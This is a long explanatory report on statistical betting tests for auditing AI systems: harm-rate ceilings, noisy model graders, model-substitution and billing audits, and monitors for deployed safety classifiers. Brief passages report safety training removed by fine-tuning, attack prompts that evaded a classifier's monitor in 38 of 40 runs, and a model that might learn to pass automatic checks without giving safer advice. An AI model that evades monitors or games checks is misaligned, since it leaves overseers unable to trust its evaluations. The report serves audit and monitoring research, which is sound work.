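Real graders are often much worse than the one in the example. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety filter on six categories of harmful text. In three of them, only 18–36% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. In the other three, the filter flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless texts per category, but samples that small cannot rule out a false-flag rate of 3.2%, 32 times the example's 0.1%.

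A tester also cannot assume that labeling errors are all in the same direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a Claude model graded 855 responses from AI agents with memory. A human check of its labels found that the model had wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe responses and missed only 2 of 177 unsafe ones. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that three of its judges had the opposite tendency, missing violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses. For one of them, misses outnumbered false flags by about fourteen to one.

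### Human review of flagged outputs

The simplest remedy is for people to check every flag and count only the harms they confirm. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate can never exceed the true rate, so the chance of rejecting a true claim stays at or below 5% however bad the grader is. The invented developer's confirmed rate would be 2.7 in 10,000. The test would take about 31,000 replies instead of 23,000, but people would have to read only about 40 of them.

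This review cannot support a claim, because it does not find the harms that the grader missed. If the grader caught only 30% of harms, the invented developer's confirmed rate would be 0.9 in 10,000, and the developer would seem to comply.

People also have to read a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how many harms were missed. If they read m outputs and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/m on the rate of missed harms. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and a model's true rate is half that. If the tester knows accurately from a very long log that the confirmed rate is 0.45 in 10,000, the tester must show that the missed rate is below 0.55 in 10,000. This requires a sample of about 54,500 unflagged outputs, all harmless, and the model would pass 76% of the time.

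### Building the error rates into the claim

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, nobody has to review the flags. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate:

f + (s − f) × p0

In the example, this limit is 10.9 in 10,000. A bettor who tests the flags against it needs about 213,000 replies to expose the invented developer. That is nine times as many as with perfect labels, because the false flags add noise.

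The same relationship gives an estimate of the harm rate:

(observed flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for model graders. Lee and colleagues add an interval that allows for uncertainty in f and s, which the tester must estimate from human labels. For rare harms, nearly all the uncertainty that these estimates add to the corrected rate comes from f. With 10,000 human-checked harmless outputs, the corrected rate has a standard error of at least 3.5 in 10,000, however many outputs the model grades. This error is larger than the gap between the invented developer's true rate and its ceiling.

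Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the grader's labels improve on the human labels alone. For a model whose harmful-output rate is near a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, a grader that catches 90% of harms meets this condition only if its false-flag rate is below about 0.7 in 10,000. The grader in the example has a false-flag rate fourteen times that limit.

A method that combines a small set of human labels with many model labels is better suited to common failures than to rare ones. One simulation uses a failure-rate limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels. The researchers also tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, and with reliable graders it certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone did. Their bound on false certification includes an error term that shrinks only as the human-labelled set gains harmful examples.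 If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a random set of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one. The researchers acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the grader's estimated error rates to plausible ranges, which adds some bias but reduces random variation. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of simpler methods, or 30% lower when it split the data into groups by the grader's confidence. The method is useful for an internal estimate but doesn't limit the chance of falsely accusing a developer.

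### Error rates do not transfer reliably

A false-flag rate measured on a benchmark may not hold in real traffic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text as AI-written. On real English-only pages the measured rate was 4.5%, although the method overstates it somewhat. If the example grader's false-flag rate rose by the same factor, flags would rise to about 46 in 10,000 and the corrected test would reject a true claim after about 6,000 replies.

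A grader's error rates also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader's quality was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Reusing one model's calibration for the other can reverse a comparison between them. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected estimate put the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

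Lee and colleagues point out that their correction remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. A developer who releases a new version of a model should therefore collect fresh human labels for it. A change in writing style alone might alter the grader's error rates, which is why *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures safety graders' errors separately for different styles of output.

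### Correcting predictions with a few human labels

Prediction-powered methods avoid the need to know the error rates. A model predicts each output's harm, and people label a random selection of outputs to correct the predictions. Let g_t be the predicted probability that output t is harmful, and let π_t be the probability that the tester buys a human label for it. L_t is 1 if the tester buys the label and 0 otherwise. The corrected outcome is

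Z_t = g_t + (L_t / π_t) × (Y_t − g_t)

Since L_t equals 1 with probability π_t, the expected value of L_t/π_t is 1. For any given output, the expected value of Z_t is therefore g_t + (Y_t − g_t) = Y_t, whatever the prediction g_t was. The bettor can replace Y_t with Z_t in the wealth formula.

If the conditional rate is at most p0, the wealth still cannot grow on average, and Ville's inequality applies as long as the wealth never falls below zero. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) proves this for the opposite claim, that a risk is at or above a limit. Bad predictions slow the test but don't invalidate it.

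The tester's wealth must stay nonnegative, which limits how few labels the tester can collect. If the model predicts certain harm and a human finds none, Z_t is 1 − 1/π_t, which is negative unless π_t is 1. With a stake of 2, people must check at least two thirds of such flags. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gives a general minimum checking rate that would apply here to every output, flagged or not. However, the tester can check a far smaller share of the outputs with a prediction of zero, because a label can only raise the wealth, by revealing a harm. Checking every flag and a small random sample of the rest therefore uses labels most efficiently.

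Csillag and colleagues estimated the prevalence of diabetes using predictions from survey answers and true diagnoses for about 1% of people. Their intervals contained the true prevalence and were narrower than those from the diagnoses alone. An interval that treated the predictions as true missed the true prevalence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, also adjust the predictions' weight based on how well they matched earlier labels.

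Supporting a ceiling still takes many labels, however good the predictions are. The bettor now bets that the harm rate is below p0. If people read a share π of the unflagged outputs, a missed harm in that sample gives Z_t = 1/π, so the bettor can stake at most about π without risking all the wealth. Each output then multiplies the wealth by at most 1 + π × p0 on average, so reaching 20 takes at least about 3/(π × p0) outputs. Since people read a share π of them, they need at least 3/p0, or 30,000, labels.

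A useful grader reduces the human labeling needed to test a model that produces occasional harms. If the model's harm rate is half the ceiling, checking every flagged reply and 10% of the rest takes about 84,000 human labels on average, compared with 195,000 if people label everything.

### Choosing which labels to buy

The tester can also vary π_t to label outputs more often when the prediction is uncertain. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) reports that this can save over 80% of the labels classical methods need. Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the best labelling probability is roughly proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. The tester would then label an output with a 1% chance of harm about 30 times as often as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

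This works only if the predicted chances are about right. If the grader is overconfident, fewer labels would go to its misses, a weakness that Zhou, Xie and Liu also found in Neyman allocation. The tester has to fix the probabilities π_t in advance, as when drawing prompts. If a reviewer picks suspicious outputs by hunch, π_t is unknown and the correction fails.

### Labels that arrive late

Some harms take weeks to emerge, as when bad medical advice leads to a hospital visit. Suppose instead that users report harmful replies within a day, but reviewers take a month to clear harmless ones. A tester who bets on labels as they arrive would at first see almost nothing but harm and reject a true claim. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments, where the treatment can affect which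 outcomes have arrived by a given date.

A tester who wants to refute a ceiling can run a valid test while some labels are pending by keeping the outputs in their original order, fixing each stake when the output appears, and treating every pending output as harmless. A harmful label that arrives later can only raise the wealth, so the provisional wealth is never higher than it would be with complete labels. Rejecting the ceiling when the provisional wealth reaches 20 is therefore valid. For the bet that supports the ceiling, the tester must wait for the labels or treat pending outputs as harmful.

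This argument assumes that the ceiling holds for each output given the true outcomes of all earlier ones, including those nobody knows yet. That may not hold if harms develop over overlapping periods and share a cause. If the claim limits the rate only given outcomes at least h steps old, the tester can no longer multiply successive bets. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes splitting the bets into h series, each containing every h-th bet, and combining the results. According to *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), the combined evidence is not generally an e-process, but the tester can still use it with a threshold e × ln h times as high. With one bet a day and a lag of 30 days, the threshold rises from 20 to about 185, and each series gets only a thirtieth of the bets.

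### Many outputs from one user

Harmful replies often come in clusters. Suppose every conversation has 20 replies, and one conversation in 5,000 produces ten harmful ones. The average is exactly 1 in 10,000, so the traffic-average claim is true. But if a bettor stakes 2 on each reply, a single bad conversation multiplies their wealth by about 59,000. This bettor would reject the true claim about 48% of the time, because after the first harmful reply in a conversation, the chance of another is far above the claimed rate p0.

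The solution is to draw whole conversations at random and make one bet on each. If conversation j has N_j replies, of which H_j are harmful, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ (H_j − p0 × N_j)

If the average rate per reply is at most p0, the expected value of the bracket is at most zero, however closely the replies within a conversation are related. The stake can be at most 1/p0 divided by the largest possible number of replies in a conversation. If the same people return often, the tester should sample users instead of conversations and count all their replies over a fixed period.

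Researchers who run online experiments have long known about this problem. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) notes that ignoring such dependence altogether leads to "massive overconfidence". Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, construct a confidence sequence for measures such as the slowest 5% of requests that accounts for customers who send many related requests. Its guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples, so it would be a poor choice when only a few users encounter any harm.

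### When graders disagree about harm

All these corrections use some human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues say that subjective tasks, such as judging safety, remain an unsolved problem.

Disagreement between graders varies greatly. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language models graded about 280,000 responses on a range of benchmarks and were unanimous on only 22%. By contrast, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two model graders agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. That comparison used 80 examples, too few to rule out a false-flag rate of 3% even with a perfect score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such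 as finance, and better at recognising explicit violence.

Reviewers may disagree about which outputs are harmful, so a developer can define harm in advance as, for example, whatever a majority of three qualified reviewers call harmful. If it hasn't, the tester can run the analysis twice, first counting only the outputs that all the reviewers call harmful and then counting those that any of them does. If the claimed ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and the two rates are 1.5 and 6 in 10,000, the developer has exceeded its ceiling on either definition. If the rates are 0.6 and 6, the verdict depends on the definition, however much data the tester collects.

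Another option is to define harm as failing a named automatic check. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an assistant's released answers to fail rule-based checks of dosages, contraindications and citations. This makes the checker's labels correct by definition, but the claim covers only what the checker can detect, and they say other harms need separate safeguards. In their setting the developer also trains the model on the checker's verdicts, so the failure rate could fall because the model has learned to pass the checks without giving safer advice.

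## Experiments in auditing language models with few or chosen prompts

The sample sizes given so far were calculated, but several research groups have also run betting tests on language models. They mostly tested for faults they had planted, so they knew the correct verdict. Tens or hundreds of prompts were usually enough, compared with the 23,000 replies needed to expose the invented developer, because the faults were much larger.

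### Has the model changed since its last evaluation?

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that a model still behaves as it did at its last evaluation. This claim sets no ceiling on the rate of harmful outputs. A company might want to check it after fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data), and a regulator might want to confirm that a deployed model still matches the version it certified.

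The auditor sends each prompt to the old and new versions of the model, and a scoring program rates both replies between 0 and 1, for example on toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two versions' score distributions is at most a tolerance ε. If ε is 0, any difference between the distributions violates the null hypothesis.

A small neural network φ places the bets. It converts each score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2, and each prompt multiplies the wealth by

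(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

After each batch of prompts, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, so the network learns how the two versions differ. The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average gap between φ(old score) and φ(new score) that any network of this kind could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the wealth cannot grow on average.

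For the toxicity tests, the researchers took three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during the fine-tuning. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. Versions that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect.

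To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, using different random seeds. The test falsely detected a change in 1 of 24 runs for Llama and in none for the other two models. A conventional test of whether two samples share a distribution, repeated after every batch, raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models.

Richter and colleagues chose their tolerances by measuring changes that an auditor might consider acceptable. The smallest, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test always detected each of the five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or translation. One of these had become more toxic than a version trained to refuse fewer requests.

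At two tolerances that one version supposedly met, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three alarms at a 5% rate. The probability of three or more is 11.6%, so the alarms could plausibly be due to chance. They may also have been correct, because the researchers could only estimate the true distance. For two of the versions without safety training, the estimate kept rising as the network received more data.

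The translation test checked whether Llama 3 differed from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, by more than a tolerance, set as the difference between Llama with and without worked examples in the prompt. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, Aya scored 0.297, while Llama scored 0.168 without examples and 0.177 with them. The test detected a difference above the tolerance in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, it detected none in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples had raised the larger Llama's score almost to Aya's, so the tolerance was about as large as the difference between the models.

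A regulator using this test needs continued access to the certified version and has to investigate every alarm, because an improvement can also trigger one. Noisy scores slowed detection but did not prevent it. The test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which cause bad behaviour only on particular inputs.

Increases in rare harms are hard to detect for the same reason. If a harmful reply scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the distance between two versions is smaller than the difference between their harm rates, so even a tolerance of 0.0038 would let the rate rise from 1 to 39 in 10,000. With no tolerance, detecting a rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000 would take about 57,000 prompts, each sent to both versions, even if the bettor knew both rates.

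### An auditor who searches for failures

Practitioners often test an AI system on only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one in light of the previous results. Zhou and colleagues asked what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that is large enough to matter, at least 5% of the total in their experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a required level. Their test sets two hypotheses against each other:

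- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists.
- The *auditor's null* is that this auditor will find one. More exactly, at some point within the first m observations, the auditor will settle on failing groups and choose only those from then on.

In each round, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random input from it and grades the model's answer. Let a be the required accuracy and b the lower accuracy that the auditor suspects. The auditor tests the model's null hypothesis with the likelihood-ratio bet described earlier, counting wrong answers instead of harmful outputs. The auditor can fix b or estimate it from earlier answers. The auditor can also split the money among accounts that open at successive observations, as in the tests for a late rise in the harm rate.

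The bet against the auditor's null is that accuracy is above a, and it starts only at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test is more likely to reject this null when it is false than when it is true. An auditor with a budget of 40 who has found no failing group after 30 observations cannot rule out finding one in the next ten.

The audit ends when either test's wealth passes 20. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, because an auditor cannot settle on a failing group if none exists, so the total false-alarm probability stays at 5%.

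Both nulls can be false, however. Suppose a model fails at chemistry and the auditor keeps rotating through chemistry, biology and physics. The auditor never settles on the failure mode, so the model can correctly "pass" this audit. The researchers' main theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, if a failing group exists, the auditor eventually chooses only failing groups. Under this condition, the two nulls become complements as the budget m grows, so exactly one is true, and passing the audit means that the model has no failure mode.

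An auditor can settle on failing groups only if at least one exists, and the theorem assumes that the auditor will do so whenever one exists. The theorem therefore depends entirely on the auditor's ability to find failing groups, which the audit does not measure. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where errors occur can meet this assumption in the long run, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed within 40 observations.

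### What the search found

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark but simulated whether each answer was right. The required accuracy was 85%. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, and the failing models' accuracy on it ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. An automated auditor retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the model would fail. The budget m was 40, and each run could use up to 250 questions.

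Across 100 runs per setting, the best of the methods that had to search for the failure estimated b from earlier answers and divided its money among starting points. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance could finish in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed failing models, and the researchers warn that these passes could be misread as proof that the models were robust.

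No method gave a false alarm in 100 runs, which rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3% in that setting. This was an easy case, though, because the sound model answered 92–96% of chemistry questions correctly, well above the required 85%.

The second experiment used human labels from a real system, which extracted information about patients' housing, substance use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but only 58% in its worst category. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Among the methods that had to search, the one that had done best on the science questions again found the failure most often. The researchers repeated the audit 40 times on the same notes. Because the system did have a failure mode,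 these runs cannot measure the rate of false alarms. A third experiment, on a bird-image classifier, again simulated which answers were right.

All the auditors were automated, so the experiments do not show how well human auditors would search. Zhou and colleagues also note that an auditor who writes new test cases, instead of drawing real inputs at random, may find a failing group that makes up less than 5% of real inputs.

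### Why 20 observations can be enough

Suppose the auditor has found a group in which 40% of answers are wrong, while the claim allows 15%. A well-chosen bet multiplies the wealth by 2.7 at each wrong answer and by 0.71 at each right one. The growth rate is

0.4 ln(0.40/0.15) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.85) ≈ 0.18

so the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 answers. Wrong answers are common in this group, and there are far more of them than the claim allows.

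The invented developer's true rate is 3 in 10,000, so 20 random replies have a 99.4% chance of containing no harmful output. For a developer exactly at the ceiling, that chance is 99.8%. Because these probabilities are so close, no test with a 5% false-alarm probability could have more than a 5.4% chance of exposing the invented developer from 20 random replies. Twenty clean replies wouldn't support the developer's claim either, since they rule out only rates above about 14%.

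Choosing the group well helps, but a few replies still aren't enough. If all the harmful replies came from one group that made up 5% of traffic, the rate in that group would be 60 in 10,000. An auditor who knew the group and tested whether its rate was at most 1 in 10,000 would still need more than 200 replies on average.

An auditor who finds a sufficiently bad prompt can refute the claim that the developer's rate holds for every input with just twenty replies. If a prompt produces harmful output one time in five, a bettor who bets on that rate multiplies their wealth by 2,000 at the first harmful output, which takes five attempts on average.

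### Checking the bill

Betting tests can also check whether a provider overcharges. Most providers charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and a model can produce the same text using different tokens. A dishonest provider could therefore report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one, and the customer couldn't tell from the text.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for an auditor who can see the model's next-token probabilities. For each output, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, subtracts this from the number billed to get E, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λE. The estimate is right on average, so the wealth cannot grow on average if the provider bills honestly.

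The researchers simulated providers serving small Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, with prompts from Chatbot Arena. In 150 runs per model, each with up to 100 outputs, the test never flagged an honest provider. Within about 70 outputs, it caught the dishonest ones, which split up to three tokens per output. For the Llama model, λ was 0.07, so one extra token per output raises the wealth by 7% on average. At that rate, it takes at least 44 outputs on average for the wealth to reach 20.

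The guarantee requires that 1 + λE never be negative, however short an honest provider's bill is. Velasco and colleagues chose λ from 400 honestly billed outputs, with a 10% margin, so a more extreme output could still break the condition. They also had full access to the models, which a commercial provider would have to grant voluntarily or under legal compulsion.

### Is the advertised model the one that answers?

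A provider might also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) tested for this by comparing a provider's replies with those of a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider and gets eight replies to the same prompt from the local copy. A scoring rule assigns each of the nine replies a probability of being the provider's, and the auditor's bet pays nine times the probability given to the provider's actual reply. If the provider serves the advertised model, the nine replies are interchangeable and the average payoff is exactly 1, however good the scoring rule is.

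The advertised model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The substitutes were two compressed copies of it and a model a third of its size. The replies were real, but Bortolato simulated the routing, sending the substitute either 30% of all queries or half the queries of certain kinds. In another scenario, the provider served a "sharpened" version of the advertised model, which gave its most likely answers more often. The prompts asked for random digits, a number, a colour or coin flips, because different models' answers deviate from randomness in different ways.

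The table gives the median number of queries to detection when the auditor chose prompts according to which had paid off so far.

| What the provider did | Scoring rule trained beforehand on a guessed substitute | Scoring rules learned during the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sent some queries to another model | 23–50 | 36–218 |
| Served a sharpened version | never detected | 78–130 |

A good guess about the substitute therefore speeds up the audit, but a bad one can make it useless. Splitting the money between the two approaches reduced this risk. Choosing prompts adaptively took up to 61% fewer queries than drawing them at random. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of 400 runs, which is consistent with the 5% limit. When Bortolato broke the test's main condition by comparing the provider's reply with local replies to a different prompt, every run raised a false alarm.

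The audit used only small models and four kinds of prompt. It also needs a local copy of the advertised model. A provider that recognised requests for random digits could use the advertised model for those and cheat on other requests.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports similar sample sizes. When a substitute answered 30% of queries, a betting test took about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated one. When the substitute answered every query, the test took about 8 and 17 queries, respectively. *SLICE* (2026), which estimates the share of queries sent to a substitute, explains why so few queries are enough. On its prompts, each model's most common reply was one that the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence.

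The betting test can miss small differences. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, it detected a change in temperature, which controls how random replies are, in fewer than 1% of runs of 200 queries. Such a change may not be a breach. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers run the same model with different settings, so an audit has to allow for a range of legitimate behaviour. Its test, which uses a fixed batch of 200 requests instead of betting, raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Bortolato's test would treat running the advertised model at a lower temperature as a violation, so the provider's claim would need to specify the settings.

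### From large faults to rare harms

False alarms stayed near or below 5% wherever the experimenters met the tests' conditions. Some of these checks are weak on their own, since even zero false alarms in 24 runs would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 12%. But the 5% limit is proved mathematically for tests that meet these conditions, so the experiments mainly had to show that the software and the data met them.

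The evidence on power is much harder to apply to rare harms, because the experiments mostly tested far larger differences. The invented developer exceeds its ceiling by 2 in 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points. In the simulated science test, accuracy in chemistry was at least 8 points too low, and most of the substitution tests replaced 10% or more of the replies.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how quickly statistical power falls as effects shrink. Their method looks for properties of a question that are associated with more errors, then tests those associations on separate examples. Its samples of 115 to 160 examples are about as small as those in the audits above, though it isn't a betting test. In simulations, it confirmed a real difference of 5 percentage points in error rate at most 1% of the time and one of 15 points less than 10% of the time.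 The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time.

A direct experiment on rare harms would make a model produce a planted harm in 3 of every 10,000 replies and run the test until it rejected the developer's claimed rate. At 26,000 replies per run, 100 runs would require about 2.6 million graded replies. This is feasible with automatic grading, since Richter and colleagues' toxicity tests used 96,000 prompts for each altered version. But a typical grader would wrongly flag more replies than there were planted harms, so it would be better to plant something a program can recognise without error, such as a fixed phrase.

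## Experiments on streams whose error rates change

The audits in the previous section mostly tested faults that stayed the same throughout. Researchers have also run tests on data that arrive in order and become harder, or just different, partway through. They create the change themselves, so they know when it starts and can measure how long the test takes to raise an alarm. The errors in these experiments are mostly wrong answers and predictions, at rates of several percent or more, rather than rare harms.

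### Has the error rate risen past a tolerance?

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) asked how to raise an alarm only when a change in the data makes a model substantially worse, a question that much of the later work has adopted. Existing monitors typically raised an alarm at any change. In one of their illustrations, one of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but a model that separates the classes well keeps working, so nobody needs to intervene. Similarly, a chatbot's users could move from recipes to tax questions without any rise in its harmful-output rate.

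Their null hypothesis is that the running average of the error rate since deployment never exceeds the rate before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. Nobody knows the earlier rate exactly, so the tester calculates an upper bound on it from a labelled sample. The tester also keeps a lower bound on the running average that holds at all times, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The tester splits the permitted false-alarm probability between the two bounds, usually equally.

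The same test works with a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy or a developer's claimed ceiling. For rare harms, a test against a fixed limit needs much less data. Suppose a developer has stated no ceiling, and a tester finds 10 harmful outputs among 100,000 before release. The 97.5% upper bound on the pre-release rate is then 1.8 in 10,000. To show that a new rate of 3 in 10,000 exceeds this bound, a bettor needs about 120,000 outputs, compared with 23,000 against a stated ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

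The software library MAPIE now includes the method, which still needs at least some labels after deployment.

### Saving labels with predictions

Zhang and colleagues tested the same null hypothesis with few human labels by adding another model's predictions, which they corrected as described earlier. At each step, their monitor received one correct label and 15 inputs without labels. The deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from general-knowledge and medical benchmarks. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, which were ones that a larger model had got wrong.

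The error rate passed its limit at about step 280. On average, the monitor that used predictions raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the labels raised it at about step 530. By the time of the alarm, the model had been answering the harder questions for 300 steps, and the predictions had reduced the number of labels needed by only 30 out of 530. Better predictions led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the predictor and about step 509 with the weakest predictor.

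An experiment with increasingly noisy images gave a similar saving. The error rate passed its limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with predictions and step 800 with labels alone. A label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* raised no alarm during the run.

These delays are short partly because Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. Allowing only 5% would delay every alarm. In a separate check on streams whose error rates stayed within the limit, the false-alarm rate remained below a 15% target at every step.

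The method is less suitable for rare harms. An ordinary outcome is 0 or 1, but a corrected one can lie between −1 and 2 if the monitor relies fully on the predictions. The wider range increases the fixed part of the margin of error, which already makes up most of the margin when harms are few.

### A ceiling at every query

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) tested a claim much closer to a developer's ceiling. Their system answers each question with a set of candidate answers, and a miss is a set that leaves out the correct one. The null hypothesis is that the conditional miss rate does not exceed a certified ceiling at any query. The operator may replace the model, its documents or its settings at any time, but must first certify a ceiling for the new version on fresh labelled questions. A single bettor's wealth carries over from each version to the next.

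In the main experiment, a small Qwen2.5 model scored the options in multiple-choice exam questions. Some streams switched to one of 14 subjects after 500 queries, and a separate audit had determined which switches were harmful, meaning that they pushed the miss rate above the ceiling. With a total false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries on all 210 streams with a harmful switch and on none of the 222 with a harmless switch or no switch. It received the correct answer to every query, so an alarm could require up to 4,500 labels after the switch.

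The perfect score is partly due to the design. The audit put switches with an uncertain effect in a separate category, and the streams drew on the same pool of questions, so they were not independent trials. Simulations with a ceiling of 10% better show the test's limits. By query 5,000, the betting test had detected a rise to 14.6% or more in about 99% of runs, but a rise to 12.3% in only 60%. A version that split its bets among several betting rules and starting times detected the smaller rise in 76% of runs. A version that uses only recent data, from Timans, Verma and colleagues' *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), detected it about as often.

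Dubey and Huo also tested the effect of a long good record. After 50,000 harmless queries, their divided-money version detected a later rise 99.8% of the time. Starting a new test at each update and dividing the false-alarm probability among the tests detected it 27% or 91% of the time, depending on the division. This supports the earlier advice to keep some money back for later.

With 100 labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10%, however, the certified ceiling was 17.5%, and the monitor is meant not to raise an alarm for miss rates between the two. With 1,000 questions, the ceiling was 12.1% for the first version and rose to 15% over 100 updates because each new certificate got a smaller share of the permitted error.

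When the researchers swapped in a smaller model, skipped certification and kept the threshold calibrated for the old model, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, compared with 9.9% when they recalibrated the threshold.

### Alarms that react to any change

Some monitors need no labels because they test for a change in the data rather than in the error rate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied such a monitor to four safety classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The null hypothesis is that the classifier's scores have the same distribution as at the start, so it sets no ceiling on the error rate. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 and raises an alarm when their distributions differ by more than a threshold.

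Each of the 800 test streams consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful ones such as published jailbreaks. Every stream set off an alarm, but in 68 the alarm came before the change. In another 38, a matching stream without any change also set off an alarm. Leong counts the remaining 694, or 86.8%, as valid detections. The average delay was about 40 prompts when the monitor compared 100 scores at a time. The monitor raised false alarms in 2–10% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, and those streams were only 500 prompts long.

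Such alarms are fast but poor evidence of harm. When Leong tested one classifier on a more varied mixture of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the varied traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The monitor also missed successful attacks. When an attacker had optimised prompts to fool a classifier, the classifier gave them low scores, as it did harmless prompts, and its monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

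In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor to ignore harmless changes without setting a ceiling. It estimates how the mix of inputs has changed, reweights old labelled data to match, and bets that the model's new errors differ from the reweighted old ones. The null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged and the estimate of the new mix is accurate.

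A second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, helps find the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs probably differ too much from the old data. If only the main monitor does, the correct answers for familiar inputs have probably changed.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of people in a medical spending survey without changing how reliable the model's predictions were. In results averaged over 200 runs, a standard monitor raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. When the researchers brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe change but not for the mild or moderate ones.

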